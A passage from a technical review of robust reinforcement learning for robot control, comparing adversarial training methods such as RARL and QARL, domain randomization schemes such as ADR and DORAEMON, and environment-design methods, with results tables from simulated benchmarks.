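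If the steps are below a stated size, every gain in the sequence remains robustly stabilizing, and the sequence converges to the equilibrium at a sublinear rate, which is slower than shrinking the error by a fixed factor per update. The cost is not convex in the protagonist's gain, but every stationary point is an equilibrium, so the updates can't get stuck at a poor solution. The proof requires exact gradients.

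The method works in the one-variable game at λ = 2.5. The largest step the theorem allows moves the protagonist from 0.86 to 0.886, close to the equilibrium at 0.884. The alternating method started from the same point and failed two rounds later. The two methods differ only in how far the protagonist moves before the adversary responds.

An engineer can check whether a gain is robustly stabilizing by solving a semidefinite program, a standard type of convex optimization problem. Zhang and colleagues also developed a procedure that turns a merely stabilizing gain into a robustly stabilizing one. In their example, even simultaneous updates of both players converged to the equilibrium after this correction.

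The double loop would take a lot of computation with neural networks, because the trainer would have to retrain the adversary almost fully after every small change to the protagonist. There is also no known reason to expect every stationary point of a neural-network game to be an equilibrium.

### Taxi

On real benchmarks it is usually unclear whether a weak result comes from the game or from the training. In *Online Robust Reinforcement Learning with Model Uncertainty*, Wang and Zou (2021) ran a comparison that removes most of this doubt. Their uncertainty set contains every transition law that follows the nominal dynamics with probability 1 − R and an arbitrary distribution with probability R. They turned this into a game for RARL by letting the adversary choose a state and having the simulator move there with probability R.

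This game has the same solution as the robust MDP. The adversary's best choice is always the state with the lowest value, whatever action the agent takes, so it does equally well moving at the same time as the agent or after it.

Wang and Zou's robust Q-learning needs no adversary. It keeps a table with the value of each action in each state. Ordinary Q-learning updates an entry using the value of the next state the agent reached. The robust version instead uses a weighted average, with weight 1 − R on that value and weight R on the lowest value of any state. Wang and Zou prove that the table converges to the robust optimum with probability one if the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate, and that the method needs as much data as ordinary Q-learning, up to a constant factor.

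Wang and Zou compared robust Q-learning with RARL on Taxi, a standard small task in which a taxi picks up a passenger on a grid and delivers them. After each training iteration, they ran both policies in an environment that sometimes jumped to the lowest-value state. Robust Q-learning earned more reward, and its reward varied less. Both methods stored values in tables, so neural-network approximation can't explain the gap, and the game was correct by construction. The alternating training is the most likely cause. However, the evidence comes from one task, and the training reward curves don't rule out that RARL would catch up with different phase lengths.

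### Linear control with a known limit on the disturbance

In *Enforcing Robust Control Guarantees Within Neural Network Policies*, Donti, Roderick and colleagues (2020) compared RARL with controllers they could prove stable. Each system's state x changes at the rate Ax + Bu + Gw, where u is the control input and w is a disturbance whose length is at most that of Cx + Du. The disturbance can thus grow with the state and, unless D is zero, with the control input. Two of the five systems had five state variables and random matrices. The other three were a cart balancing a pole, a quadrotor in a vertical plane and a microgrid.

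The table compares RARL with a robust linear controller. Each controller was tested under the original dynamics and under a disturbance chosen to maximize that controller's cost. "Unstable" means that the cost was orders of magnitude above those of the other methods.

| System | RARL, original | RARL, worst-case | Linear, original | Linear, worst-case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random matrices, D = 0 | 27 | unstable | 253 | 1,009 |
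| Random matrices, D not 0 | 147 | unstable | 199 | 1,900 |
| Cart and pole | 8.3 | 41.2 | 10.2 | 42.2 |
| Quadrotor | 12.2 | 63.1 | 13.8 | 64.8 |
| Microgrid | 0.67 | 2.17 | 0.73 | 0.99 |

RARL had a lower cost than the linear controller under the original dynamics on all five systems. In the worst case, it roughly matched the linear controller on the cart and the quadrotor but became unstable on the two random systems. The linear controller is provably stable under every permitted disturbance, so an equilibrium policy for the game with those disturbances would also have been stable. If RARL's training adversary could apply the same disturbances as the test, the instability came from training. Donti and colleagues also report that RARL often became unstable during training.

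Their own method doesn't depend on reaching an equilibrium. The robust linear controller has a Lyapunov function, an energy-like function of the state that decreases over time under any allowed disturbance. For each state, they compute the set of actions that make this function decrease fast enough under the worst disturbance. If the neural network outputs an action outside the set, the controller uses the nearest action inside it. The controller is therefore stable throughout training. The guarantee requires a known model and a known limit on the disturbance, and it doesn't cover cost. On the microgrid, the two versions of this method stayed stable but had worst-case costs of 7.68 and 8.91, compared with 2.17 for RARL.

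### Repairs that randomize the players

Several methods address the cycles that arise when each player replies to one fixed opponent. *Robust Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial training with Langevin Dynamics* (2020) looks for a mixed equilibrium, in which each player is a probability distribution over neural networks instead of a single network. Langevin dynamics adds random noise to every gradient update, so the parameters keep moving and, over time, visit networks roughly in proportion to how well they perform. According to a reviewer's summary of the paper, the sampling method tracked equilibria better than ordinary optimization did, even on simple problems with two variables. This evidence is experimental, and a convergence result for sampling from an idealized distribution would not automatically apply to the neural networks used in practice.

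Vinitsky and colleagues (2020) trained the protagonist against a population of adversaries, drawing one at random for each episode so that the protagonist couldn't specialize against a single opponent. In the three-state problem, a population with equal numbers of adversaries at p = 0 and p = 1 would stop the cycle, because both actions would then do equally well on average. But, like training in the single simulator with p = 0.5, it would give the protagonist no reason to prefer the coin toss, which has the best guarantee.

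### Repairs that restrain the adversary

*Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning with Dissipation Inequation Constraint* (Zhai, Luo and colleagues, 2022) points out that when a system is sensitive to disturbances or hard to stabilize, learning to upset it is easier than learning to control it. An adversary that improves too quickly fills the training data with failures, and the protagonist learns little about how to succeed. Zhai and colleagues limit the adversary with a dissipation inequality, a condition from control theory under which a disturbance can't add more energy to the system than a set multiple of its own size. The equilibrium policy in the one-variable game satisfies a condition of the same kind, which gives it its guarantee against errors in d.

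A curriculum starts with a weak adversary and strengthens it as the protagonist learns. This can help in cases like the one-variable game, where a protagonist with K = 0.618 can't train safely at λ = 3 but can at λ = 5. At λ = 5, the double-loop method raises K to 0.725, which is safe for any λ above 2.904, so the trainer can then lower λ to 3 and continue to K = 0.823.

Reddi and colleagues apply a curriculum to the adversary's rationality instead of its strength. They add an entropy bonus to the adversary's objective, weighted by a temperature α, so that the adversary chooses a push w in state s with probability proportional to exp(−J(s, w)/α), where J(s, w) is the protagonist's return after that push. If the adversary has two pushes and one lowers the return by 10 more than the other, it picks the more harmful push about 52 percent of the time at α = 100, about 73 percent at α = 10, and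 almost always at α = 1. The resulting equilibrium, called a quantal response equilibrium, approaches the ordinary one as both players' temperatures go to zero.

Their algorithm, quantal adversarial reinforcement learning (QARL), draws the temperature α from a distribution that moves gradually towards zero. Each change must be small and keep the protagonist's expected return above a threshold. In a hopping task with a threshold of 5, α fell while the protagonist's return was above 5, and otherwise rose or stayed level. Adjusting α this way prevents a failure that Reddi and colleagues saw in RARL on a task with sparse rewards, where a strong adversary can easily keep the protagonist from earning any reward, leaving it nothing to learn from.

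Reddi and colleagues derive the form of the equilibrium at each temperature, but they don't prove that their neural networks find it. Because of the threshold, the adversary may also never become fully rational if the task is hard. The final policy would then, at best, solve an easier game than the one the designer specified.

In *Taming the Adversary*, Lee and Lee restrain the adversary by changing the objective itself to the ratio

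(expected total cost) / (expected total squared disturbance)

The protagonist minimizes the ratio of cost to squared force, and the adversary maximizes it. The adversary gains from a larger push only if the cost rises proportionally faster than the squared force, so doubling every push helps it only if the cost more than quadruples. Their updates use the logarithm of the ratio, which changes the size of the protagonist's updates but not their direction.

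This resembles the one-variable game with an automatically set penalty on force. The gradient of the logarithm points in the same direction as the gradient of total cost minus λ times total squared force, with λ equal to the current value of the ratio. This penalty rises when pushes do more damage for their size and falls when they do less, so the designer doesn't have to choose λ.

In a linear system that starts away from its target, the cost is positive even without a disturbance, so the ratio grows without limit as the force approaches zero, and the adversary may do best by barely pushing. A larger push does better where the damage grows faster than the square of the force, for instance where it topples a pendulum and ends the episode with a penalty. Lee and Lee add 1 to each denominator in the update, which weakens the incentive for tiny pushes. The ratio imitates the one in H-infinity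 control, but they state that their method has no formal robustness guarantee of that type. In their simulated tests, the method had a clear advantage on a double pendulum but none on a single one.

An adversary can also be partly cooperative. *Robust Reinforcement Learning as a Stackelberg Game* (2022) models training as a game in which the protagonist commits first and the adversary responds. The adversary maximizes a weighted combination of two extreme scenarios for the protagonist, and the weight sets how conservative the protagonist becomes. The aim is to make the environment difficult but still solvable.

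The order of play affects the protagonist's gradient. A small change in the protagonist's policy can change its return in two ways, directly through its own actions and indirectly through the adversary's best reply. In a zero-sum game the indirect effect is zero to first order, because the adversary has already optimized the same quantity, so Zhang and colleagues could ignore it in their double loop. With a partly cooperative adversary the two objectives differ, so the protagonist's update needs an extra term for the predicted change in the adversary's reply, which the Stackelberg policy gradient method includes. The method's convergence and stability guarantees come from an existing general theory of learning in leader-and-follower games. They don't bound the protagonist's return against a fully hostile adversary, because the method trains against a milder one.

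### Repairs to the value estimates

Adversarial training also makes values harder to estimate. Most of these algorithms train a critic, a network that predicts the return from a state and action, and use it to update the policy. Each time the adversary changes, the returns change too, so the critic's predictions go out of date.

*UACER* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives each player several critics instead of one. If the critics' errors were independent, averaging five of them would cut the variance to a fifth. Critics trained on the same episodes share some errors, so the real reduction is smaller. The method also uses the disagreement between critics as a measure of uncertainty. Early in training it favours optimistic estimates, which encourages the policy to explore, and later it becomes more conservative. Wu and colleagues present theoretical guarantees for this rule of combining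 estimates, but these are weaker than a proof that the two policies converge to an equilibrium.

More accurate critics can remove only the instability that comes from noise. Zhang and colleagues' examples became unstable even with exact gradients, and the three-state cycle occurs when both players know every value exactly. Wu and colleagues build their main version on QARL, so the curriculum, not the ensemble, has to address those failures.

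## Methods for choosing the training environments

A curriculum for a learned adversary keeps training difficult but not impossible. Domain randomization needs the same balance when engineers choose ρ, the distribution from which simulators are sampled. A policy learns little from simulators in which the task is trivial or impossible, and it may fail on the real robot if ρ leaves out the real dynamics. Engineers set ρ in at least six ways.

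| How the simulators are chosen | What the choice optimizes | Real data needed | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ranges set by hand | Nothing; the policy maximizes its average return over them | None, or measurements to set the limits | Too narrow, or so wide that the policy is cautious or learns nothing |
| Ranges that widen as the policy succeeds | Width, while scores at the limits stay high | A calibrated starting point | Too narrow if growth stalls |
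| Widest distribution with a minimum success rate | Entropy of ρ | None | Too wide, with many unsolvable simulators |
| Distribution fitted to real data | Match between simulated and recorded motion | Logs, or repeated runs on the robot | Narrow and centred on the wrong parameters |
| Training on the worst episodes | Average return over the worst fraction | None | Cautious under ordinary conditions |
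| Adversary that designs environments | The policy's regret | None | Poor regret estimates, which favour uninformative environments |

### Ranges set by hand

The simplest method samples each parameter uniformly between limits that the engineer sets before training. Muratore and colleagues recommend starting with the few parameters that matter for the task. For example, a pendulum's length strongly affects how to balance it, but the mass of an idealized rolling ball has no effect on its motion. They also advise matching the added noise to the precision of the robot's state estimates, since too little noise is pointless and too much prevents learning.

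Some settings break the simulator. Very light bodies produce equations that standard solvers handle badly, and a negative mass has no physical meaning. A trainer can rule out negative masses by drawing the natural logarithm of the mass instead of the mass itself, so that a draw of −3 gives a mass of about 0.05 kg.

There is no general rule for how wide the randomization ranges should be. *Rethinking the Suitability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms Under Practical Transfer Constraints* (2026) compares policies trained without randomization and with four increasing levels of coverage, all tested under shifted dynamics. The best level depended on both the task and the learning algorithm. Randomization did not consistently favour any of the three algorithms, PPO, SAC and TD-MPC2, so switching algorithms does not remove the need to choose the ranges carefully.

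### Ranges that widen as the policy succeeds

Automatic domain randomization (ADR) moves the limits during training, according to how well the policy copes at the edge of each range. OpenAI introduced it in 2019 for a robot hand that manipulates a Rubik's cube. It works as follows:

1. Start each range at zero width, on a value calibrated to the real robot.
2. Pick one parameter at random and fix it at its lower or upper limit. Draw the other parameters from their current ranges, run an episode and store the score under that limit.
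3. When a limit has enough scores, average them and clear the store.
4. If the average is at or above a high threshold, move the limit outwards by a fixed step. If it is at or below a low threshold, move the limit inwards. Otherwise leave it alone.
5. Between these boundary tests, train on simulators drawn from the current ranges.

Suppose friction currently ranges from 0.7 to 0.9, the step is 0.02, and the thresholds are 20 and 10 successes per episode. If the policy averages 22 successes at a friction of 0.7, the range grows to 0.68–0.9. If it averages 8, the range shrinks to 0.72–0.9.

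Automatic domain randomization (ADR) has no explicit objective for the final ranges. It measures how wide they are by averaging the natural logarithms of their widths, a value that rises by 0.69 when every range doubles. It needs real data only for the starting point, and after that the ranges grow based on the simulator alone. They can therefore extend far beyond the real robot's values for parameters that don't matter, while the range for a single hard parameter stays narrow.

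The method also treats each parameter separately. A walker might cope with a heavy load on a floor with good grip, and with a slippery floor when unloaded, but not with both at once. Independent ranges always form a box in parameter space, so they must either include combinations that are too hard or exclude some that the walker could handle.

Boundary tests also take a lot of computation. With 17 parameters there are 34 limits, and if each limit needs 100 scores, the trainer must run 3,400 tests to give every limit one chance to move. Tiboni, Klink and colleagues (2023) also report in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* that the original implementation spent half its training time at the boundaries, which biases the policy's experience towards them.

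### The widest distribution that still allows success

Tiboni and colleagues replace the boundary tests with an explicit optimization problem. Their method, DORAEMON, looks for the distribution with the highest entropy, which here means the widest spread of dynamics, subject to a minimum success rate:

maximize H(ρ), subject to P(success) ≥ α

The engineer defines success, for instance as pushing a box to within 3 cm of its target, and chooses α. After each batch of episodes, DORAEMON updates the policy and then ρ, with a cap on how far ρ can move in one update. It doesn't need extra episodes to predict how a new distribution would affect the success rate. It reuses the K episodes of the batch and reweights them:

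estimated success rate = (1/K) Σₖ [ ρ_new(ξₖ) / ρ_old(ξₖ) ] × successₖ

If the new distribution draws a simulator twice as often as the old one, a success in that simulator counts double. Each episode therefore helps set the ranges of all parameters, not only one limit. When the estimated success rate falls below α, the method searches for the most successful distribution near the current one before widening again.

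A cart on a frictionless slope illustrates the effect of α. The motor has to hold the cart in place, and the policy can infer the slope from earlier movements. If the motor can push with at most half the cart's weight, the task is possible only on slopes of up to 30 degrees. With α = 0.5 and a uniform distribution, the range could grow to 60 degrees on either side, and half the training episodes would then be impossible. With α = 0.9, it would stop at about 33 degrees. Tiboni and colleagues tested their own version of this problem and found that policies learned the whole solvable range at every α they tried.

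Tiboni and colleagues set the threshold α to 0.5 for the other tasks because policies trained with this value generalized well on a simulated hopper. A low α wastes episodes on impossible dynamics, and a high one may stop the growth of the training distribution early. Because performance fell late in training on two of six simulated locomotion tasks, they kept the best policy found during training. They think the drop occurred because the policy met harder or infeasible dynamics. *Shaping Laser Pulses with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same rule and threshold to laser control, where the distribution of one parameter stopped changing after about four of twenty updates.

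DORAEMON as they implemented it draws parameters independently, like ADR. Curtis, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-based Domain Randomization for Learning and Sequencing Robotic Skills*, remove this restriction with a normalizing flow, a neural network that warps a simple random distribution into a complicated one. A flow can cover two separate regions, or allow heavy loads only on good floors. Their method, GoFlow, chooses ρ to maximize

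average return + a × H(ρ) − b × (change in ρ since the last update)

where a and b are weights that the designer sets. GoFlow tests the policy on simulators drawn uniformly from the full range, not from ρ, so that it can notice solvable regions that ρ has abandoned. The flow sometimes makes training unstable, and raising b reduces the instability but slows learning.

Neither method uses any information about which dynamics are likely on the real robot. They maximize the chance that ρ covers the real system, but a wide distribution may give that system little weight. Muratore and colleagues judge that adapting ρ from simulated data alone is generally less effective than using data from the robot.

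### Distributions fitted to real data

SimOpt, which Chebotar and colleagues published in 2019, alternates between the simulator and the robot. As Muratore and colleagues describe it, the trainer first learns a policy under the current ρ and runs it on the robot. The trainer then runs simulations with parameters drawn from ρ and measures how far the simulated observations are from the recorded ones, using a mix of absolute and squared differences. Finally, the trainer shifts ρ towards the parameters with the smallest discrepancy and repeats the cycle. SimOpt thus chooses ρ to match trajectories, not to maximize the return. It needs new robot data in every cycle, and Muratore and colleagues consider running half-trained policies on hardware the most likely point of failure in adaptive methods.

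Bayesian methods estimate how probable each parameter setting is, given the recorded motion. The usual formula requires the probability of that motion under each setting, which a physics simulator doesn't supply. BayesSim, by Ramos and colleagues (2019), instead runs many simulations with known parameters and trains a neural network to predict the distribution of parameters from the motion. The trainer then feeds in the real recording and uses the predicted distribution as ρ. *A Distributional Treatment of Real2Sim2Real for Object-Centric Agent Adaptation* (2025) follows this approach for robots that manipulate flexible, rope-like objects. The fitted distribution is expected to be narrower than a uniform one and denser around the true parameters.

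DROPO works from a fixed log, with no further runs on the robot, and maximizes the likelihood objective that Fickinger and colleagues proved consistent. It searches without gradients, so it works with non-differentiable simulators. Fickinger and colleagues report that it transferred better on standard benchmarks than uniform randomization, BayesSim and DROID, which matches the simulator to a single human demonstration.

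A simulator can fit the data well with the wrong parameters. Suppose a real cart weighs 1 kg, but its motor delivers only 80 percent of the commanded force. If the simulator models the motor as perfect and only the mass is fitted, the fitted mass will be 1.25 kg, and the simulator will predict every motor-driven movement exactly. But if a gust pushes the cart with 5 newtons, the real cart accelerates at 5 m/s² and the simulated one at 4 m/s². More data from motor-driven runs would only reduce the uncertainty around the wrong mass.

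If the simulator can also vary the motor's efficiency, the log determines only the ratio of mass to efficiency. A mass of 1 kg at 80 percent efficiency fits as well as 1.25 kg at 100 percent. Any single best estimate is therefore an arbitrary choice among these combinations. BayesSim can keep several of them in ρ, and Muratore and colleagues report that it recovered multiple configurations that explained the same simulated motion.

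Some methods therefore judge ρ by the return of the policy trained under it. Muratore and colleagues proposed a method that trains a policy under each of several distributions, measures each policy's return on the robot, and uses Bayesian optimization to choose the next distribution to try. This uses robot time to measure real performance directly, but each trial requires a full training run. They warn against using the simulated return instead, because the search could raise it by choosing simulators in which the task is easier.

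### Training on the worst episodes

EPOpt keeps ρ but updates the policy only on the worst episodes. Rajeswaran and colleagues draw simulators from ρ, run one episode in each, and train on the worst fraction ε. This targets the CVaR objective without modeling the worst case explicitly. They first trained on all episodes and then switched to the worst tenth, because the worst episodes early in training contain little to learn from.

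EPOpt discards most of its data, and at ε = 0.1 it uses only 24 episodes from a batch of 240 for the update. It also ranks single episodes, so it may select an easy simulator with an unlucky start over a hard simulator with a lucky one. This step needs no real data, although Rajeswaran and colleagues describe a Bayesian update that refits ρ when real data are available.

Kim and Sreenath (2026), in *Robust Adversarial Policy Optimization Under Dynamics Uncertainty*, use a gentler form of selection. They keep a set of simulators with different physical parameters and give simulator k a weight proportional to

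ρₖ exp(−β hₖ)

where hₖ estimates how well the policy does in that simulator. Suppose three simulators have equal prior weights and values of 100, 90 and 60. At β = 0 each gets a third of the samples, and at β = 0.05 the hardest gets about 74 percent. Kim and Sreenath set β so that the weights stay within a fixed distance of the prior, which prevents training from collapsing onto one simulator. In their algorithm, hₖ comes from the predicted value of the next state after a single step in simulator k. It may therefore miss parameters whose effects build up slowly.

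Training on the worst cases fails if no policy can succeed in them. If a tenth of the environments drawn from ρ have frictionless floors, EPOpt with ε = 0.1 may end up training only on those environments.

### Adversaries that design whole environments

The same problem is worse when an adversary can choose the environment freely. In the opening example, the walker's best possible return is 100 on a high-friction floor and 60 on a low-friction floor. Suppose we add a frictionless floor, where the best possible return is 0, and the current policy earns 95, 30 and 0 on the three floors. An adversary rewarded for lowering the policy's return will choose the frictionless floor. All policies get the same return there, so the walker learns nothing. The adversary has no incentive to choose a different floor because the return is already as low as it can get.

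The policy's regret on the three floors is 5, 30 and 0. A designer that maximizes regret chooses the low-friction floor, where the walker can improve most. Impossible environments have zero regret because even the best policy fails in them.

The difficulty is that nobody knows the best possible return in a newly designed environment. Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) proposed a substitute in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*. Their method, PAIRED, trains three networks: a designer, a protagonist and an antagonist. The designer proposes an environment, and the other two each attempt it several times. PAIRED then estimates regret as

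antagonist's highest return − protagonist's average return

The protagonist learns to lower this quantity, while the antagonist and the designer learn to raise it. The designer gains nothing from an environment that neither agent can solve. Dennis and colleagues prove that, if the three reach an equilibrium, the protagonist has the lowest possible worst-case regret. Neural-network training may not reach this equilibrium, for the same reasons that RARL may not reach its own.

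The estimated regret can be too low or too high. If both players earn 30 on the low-friction floor, the estimate is about 0, although the true regret is 30, and the designer moves on too early. Luck can make the estimate too high. If success in an environment is a coin toss that no policy can influence, the antagonist succeeds at least once in four attempts 94 percent of the time, while the protagonist averages 50 percent. The estimated regret then averages 0.44, although the true regret is zero.

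Later methods dropped the antagonist and estimated regret from the policy's own episodes. One of them compares the highest return the policy has earned in an environment with the return its critic predicts. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) found that such estimates tracked the success rate instead of regret, so the policy spent much of its training in environments it had already mastered. They proposed scoring an environment by p(1 − p), where p is the policy's success rate in it. The score is 0.25 at p = 0.5, falls to 0.09 at p = 0.9, and is zero if the policy always succeeds or always fails. Training on the high-scoring environments beat the regret-based methods in mazes and in a simulated robot-navigation task. However, the score requires a yes-or-no outcome, and it gives the highest possible value to an environment where success depends only on a fair coin toss.

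Exact regret would not solve everything either. *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design* (Beukman, Coward and colleagues, 2024) examines environments whose regret no policy can remove. In the example with ten doors, an agent that guesses at random loses 90 percent of the reward on average, and no policy can do better in all ten versions. A designer that maximizes regret will keep proposing doors and neglect a low-friction floor where the walker loses 50 percent of the reward but could learn to lose nothing. The walker already has the lowest possible worst-case regret, so improving on that floor would not improve the objective. The paper's refined objective fixes the policy's behaviour wherever the worst regret can't fall any further, then minimizes the worst regret in the remaining environments, and so on.

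Most of this research used mazes and other tasks in which the designer changes the layout, not a robot's friction or mass. Curtis and colleagues note that adversarial methods for choosing physical parameters can outperform sampling them uniformly from a range, but that these methods typically assume the task can be solved in every simulator.

### Measuring the robot or widening the ranges

An engineer with little time on the real robot can use it to measure the robot's parameters, or skip measurement and train over wider parameter ranges. *How Should a Simulation-to-Reality Transfer Budget Be Spent?* (Rizvi and Tomar, 2026) compared the two on a simulated pendulum. A simulator with a hidden mass of 2.0 and a hidden length of 1.5 stood in for the real robot, and the initial guess for both was 1.0. The study varied the number of measurement runs available on this stand-in from 0 to 50, and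 the width of the randomization from 0 to 50 percent on either side of the estimate. It tested 5 values of each with 10 random seeds, for a total of 250 training runs.

| Measurement runs | Parameters used in training | Average return |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Initial guess, no randomization | −771 |
| 0 | Initial guess ± 50% | −764 |
| 0 | Mass and length each from 0.3 to 3.0 | −749 |
| 5 | Estimate, no randomization | about −420 |
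| 10 | Estimate, no randomization | −344 |
| 50 | Estimate, no randomization | −337 |

Five measurement runs closed about 80 percent of the gap between no measurements and 50 runs, and ten closed nearly all of it. With any measurements available, randomization lowered the return. A width of 50 percent lowered it by 165 to 198 points, and a width of 20 percent lowered it by 18 to 35. The range from 0.3 to 3.0 contained the true parameters but did no better than the wrong guess, to within the noise.

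The average error of the estimates fell only from 1.12 to 0.64 after 50 runs, so policies reached the best returns in the study without precise knowledge of the parameters. The ordering also held at two other sizes of the initial error and two other noise levels. But randomization did help when the initial guess was furthest off and no measurements were available.

Several features of the design favour measurement. The simulator could reproduce the "real" pendulum exactly, and only two parameters were unknown. Rizvi and Tomar say their result doesn't show that measurement is better when the simulator omits some physical effect. They cite two earlier studies with such omissions, in which adapting the simulator to the task or adding random forces did well. Policies trained for 75,000 steps at every width, which may have been too few for the widest ranges. Rizvi and Tomar also don't report giving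 their policies any memory with which to identify the pendulum during an episode.

The linear theory of Fujinami and colleagues supports randomization only if the engineer designs the sampling distribution carefully. In their experiment, Rizvi and Tomar kept the randomization widths at a fixed percentage, even though the uncertainty shrank as measurements accumulated. They did not test widths that adapt to the data, which DROPO and BayesSim aim for.

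### Comparisons between the other families

Kim and Sreenath tested several methods on a simulated quadrotor that carries a load on a flexible cable. During training, the load weighed up to 0.25 kg and the cable was up to 0.5 m long. The harder test used 0.5 kg and 1 m, with random forces and torques up to twice as large. The table gives the average tracking error in centimetres, leaving out episodes that ended in a crash.

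| Method | Crashes, harder test | Error, harder test | Error, training conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (PPO) | 40% | 18.2 | 7.5 |
| RARL | 25% | 15.2 | 8.4 |
| EPOpt | 16% | 13.9 | 9.1 |
| Domain randomization | 12% | 14.6 | 7.8 |
| Kim and Sreenath's method | 0% | 9.4 | 7.6 |

EPOpt had the largest error under the training conditions, as expected of a method that concentrates on bad cases. In the harder test, its error was only slightly below that of plain randomization, and it crashed a little more often. The reported errors omit the worst episodes, which makes the methods that crashed most look better than they were. Kim and Sreenath state that the crash rates come from 20 episodes, but 20 episodes can't produce rates of 12 and 16 percent, so the rates probably pool several training runs. Their own method changes the value estimates as well as reweighting the simulators,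 so the table doesn't isolate the effect of reweighting. In a separate test on a simulated walker, removing either component reduced robustness.

Studies disagree about whether learned distributions beat wide, fixed ranges. Tiboni and colleagues trained a simulated arm to push a box while varying 17 parameters, then tested it across the full range of dynamics. Policies trained with DORAEMON succeeded in 67 percent of episodes, compared with 30 percent for ADR and 15 percent for training without randomization. LSDR, which adjusts a Gaussian distribution to raise the average return over a reference range, reached 38 percent. The ten policies trained on wide, fixed ranges succeeded in 0.02 percent of episodes, and none learned anything useful.

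Curtis and colleagues obtained a different ranking on six simulated tasks. They measured coverage, the percentage of simulators across the full range in which the policy's return exceeded a set threshold, and averaged each figure over five random seeds. They call the numbers rewards in the caption of their results table but coverage in the text.

| Task | Fixed wide ranges | No randomization | ADR | LSDR | DORAEMON | GoFlow |
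|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart and pole | 6.0 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 10.3 | 1.5 | 13.8 |
| Ant | 1.4 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 5.6 |
| Quadcopter | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Quadruped | 1.2 | 8.6 | 7.0 | 0.9 | 2.9 | 27.5 |
| Humanoid | 19.5 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 17.6 | 0.0 | 27.4 |
| Gear insertion | 0.0 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.0 | 1.2 | 3.5 |

In the tests by Curtis and colleagues, fixed ranges beat DORAEMON on three tasks and ADR on three. One likely reason is that both adaptive methods begin near the centre of the range, and Curtis and colleagues chose ranges so wide that the centre may be unsolvable. The quadruped's body mass, for example, ran from 0 to 200, so training started near 100. A method that widens its ranges only after success can't leave a starting point where the policy never succeeds. The original ADR avoids this by starting from a calibrated value. The two studies also used different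 learning algorithms, and Tiboni and colleagues gave their policies a history of past states and actions in every task.

GoFlow had the highest coverage on all six tasks, although on the humanoid its lead over fixed ranges was within the reported error. Curtis and colleagues also report the average return over the worst tenth of results, and by this measure GoFlow was best on only three of the six tasks. On the humanoid it scored 377, compared with 657 for fixed ranges. A method that concentrates training where the policy can succeed may raise coverage while improving performance less in the simulators where the policy fails.

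## Simulated tests on dynamics not seen in training

Most comparisons between robust training methods take place entirely in simulation. Researchers train a policy, change the robot's mass or the floor's friction, and measure how much return the policy loses. In the earliest tests, adversarial training did better than training with fixed dynamics, but those tests did not include a randomized policy. In later tests that do, domain randomization beats the standard adversarial methods on average but loses to the best of them in the worst case. Some newer methods beat it on both measures. Few of these later tests use dynamics outside the range that the randomized policy trained on.

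### A grid of masses and frictions

The standard test has five steps:

1. Train a policy, either at the nominal dynamics or over a range of dynamics.
2. Freeze the policy and choose two or three parameters to vary, such as torso mass and floor friction. Ten values of each give 100 or 1,000 simulators, called cells.
3. Run a few episodes in every cell and average their returns.
4. Report the return at the nominal dynamics, the average over all cells and the return in the worst cell.
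5. Repeat everything with several random seeds, because two training runs that differ only in their random numbers can produce very different policies.

The dynamics stay fixed during an episode, so the grid measures performance against a static adversary that can choose only among the cells. Domain randomization maximizes the average over cells when it samples uniformly from the same ranges. The worst cell gives an estimate of the worst-case return, which can be too high because the true worst case may lie between cells, or too low because the lowest of many noisy averages is low partly by chance. Suppose a policy has an expected return of 100 in each of 1,000 cells, and single episodes vary around it with a standard deviation of 10. With five episodes per cell, the lowest average will typically be about 85.

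A cell in a test grid lies inside the training range if its dynamics could have come up during training, so the same cell can be inside the range for one method and outside it for another. If the grid runs from half to one and a half times the standard mass, a policy trained with mass randomized over that range has trained on all of it, while a policy trained at the standard mass has trained in only one cell. RARL's protagonist also trains at the standard mass, but with pushes, so a mass grid tests whether training against pushes helps it handle a changed mass.

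The choice of test grid can determine which method scores higher. Suppose, with invented numbers, that policy A earns 100 when the mass is between 0.8 and 1.2 times the standard value and 20 outside that range, while policy B earns 85 inside it and 60 outside. If the grid varies the mass in steps of 0.1, A averages 100 and B averages 85 on the five cells from 0.8 to 1.2. On the eleven cells from 0.5 to 1.5, A averages 56 and B averages 71.

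### The first tests of RARL

Pinto and colleagues tested RARL on five robots in the physics simulator MuJoCo. Their only baseline was trust region policy optimization (TRPO) without an adversary, run at one setting. RARL also uses TRPO to train both of its players. They trained 50 policies per task with different seeds. The table gives the return of each method's best policy, tested with no disturbance and unchanged dynamics.

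| Task | TRPO | RARL |
|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum on a cart | 1,000 ± 0 | 1,000 ± 0 |
| HalfCheetah (two-legged runner) | 5,093 ± 44 | 5,444 ± 97 |
| Swimmer (three links in a viscous fluid) | 358 ± 2.4 | 354 ± 1.5 |
| Hopper (one leg) | 3,614 ± 2.2 | 3,590 ± 7.4 |
| Walker2d (two legs) | 5,418 ± 87 | 5,854 ± 159 |

RARL's best policy was 7 percent better on HalfCheetah and 8 percent better on Walker2d. The two methods were within about 1 percent of each other on Hopper and Swimmer.

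The best of 50 policies is a poor guide to a typical training run. If only one run in ten produced a working gait, a set of 50 runs would contain at least one 99.5 percent of the time. Pinto and colleagues note that only a small fraction of runs on the walker lead to stable walking. Their other plots are more informative. RARL had a higher mean return over the 50 policies on all four moving robots, and when the policies were sorted from worst to best, it had a clear advantage on HalfCheetah, Swimmer and Hopper. Some of this advantage may come from extra data. Both methods ran for the same number of iterations, but each RARL iteration gathers separate episodes for the protagonist and the adversary.

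Pinto and colleagues trained every policy at the simulator's standard mass and friction, then tested it with a different torso mass, friction coefficient, or both. TRPO's return dropped sharply when the friction moved away from its training value, and RARL's dropped less. RARL also generalized better across masses. On Hopper and HalfCheetah, where both quantities changed together, RARL had a much higher return than TRPO in most combinations. Pinto and colleagues left Swimmer out of these tests because changes in mass and friction hardly affect it.

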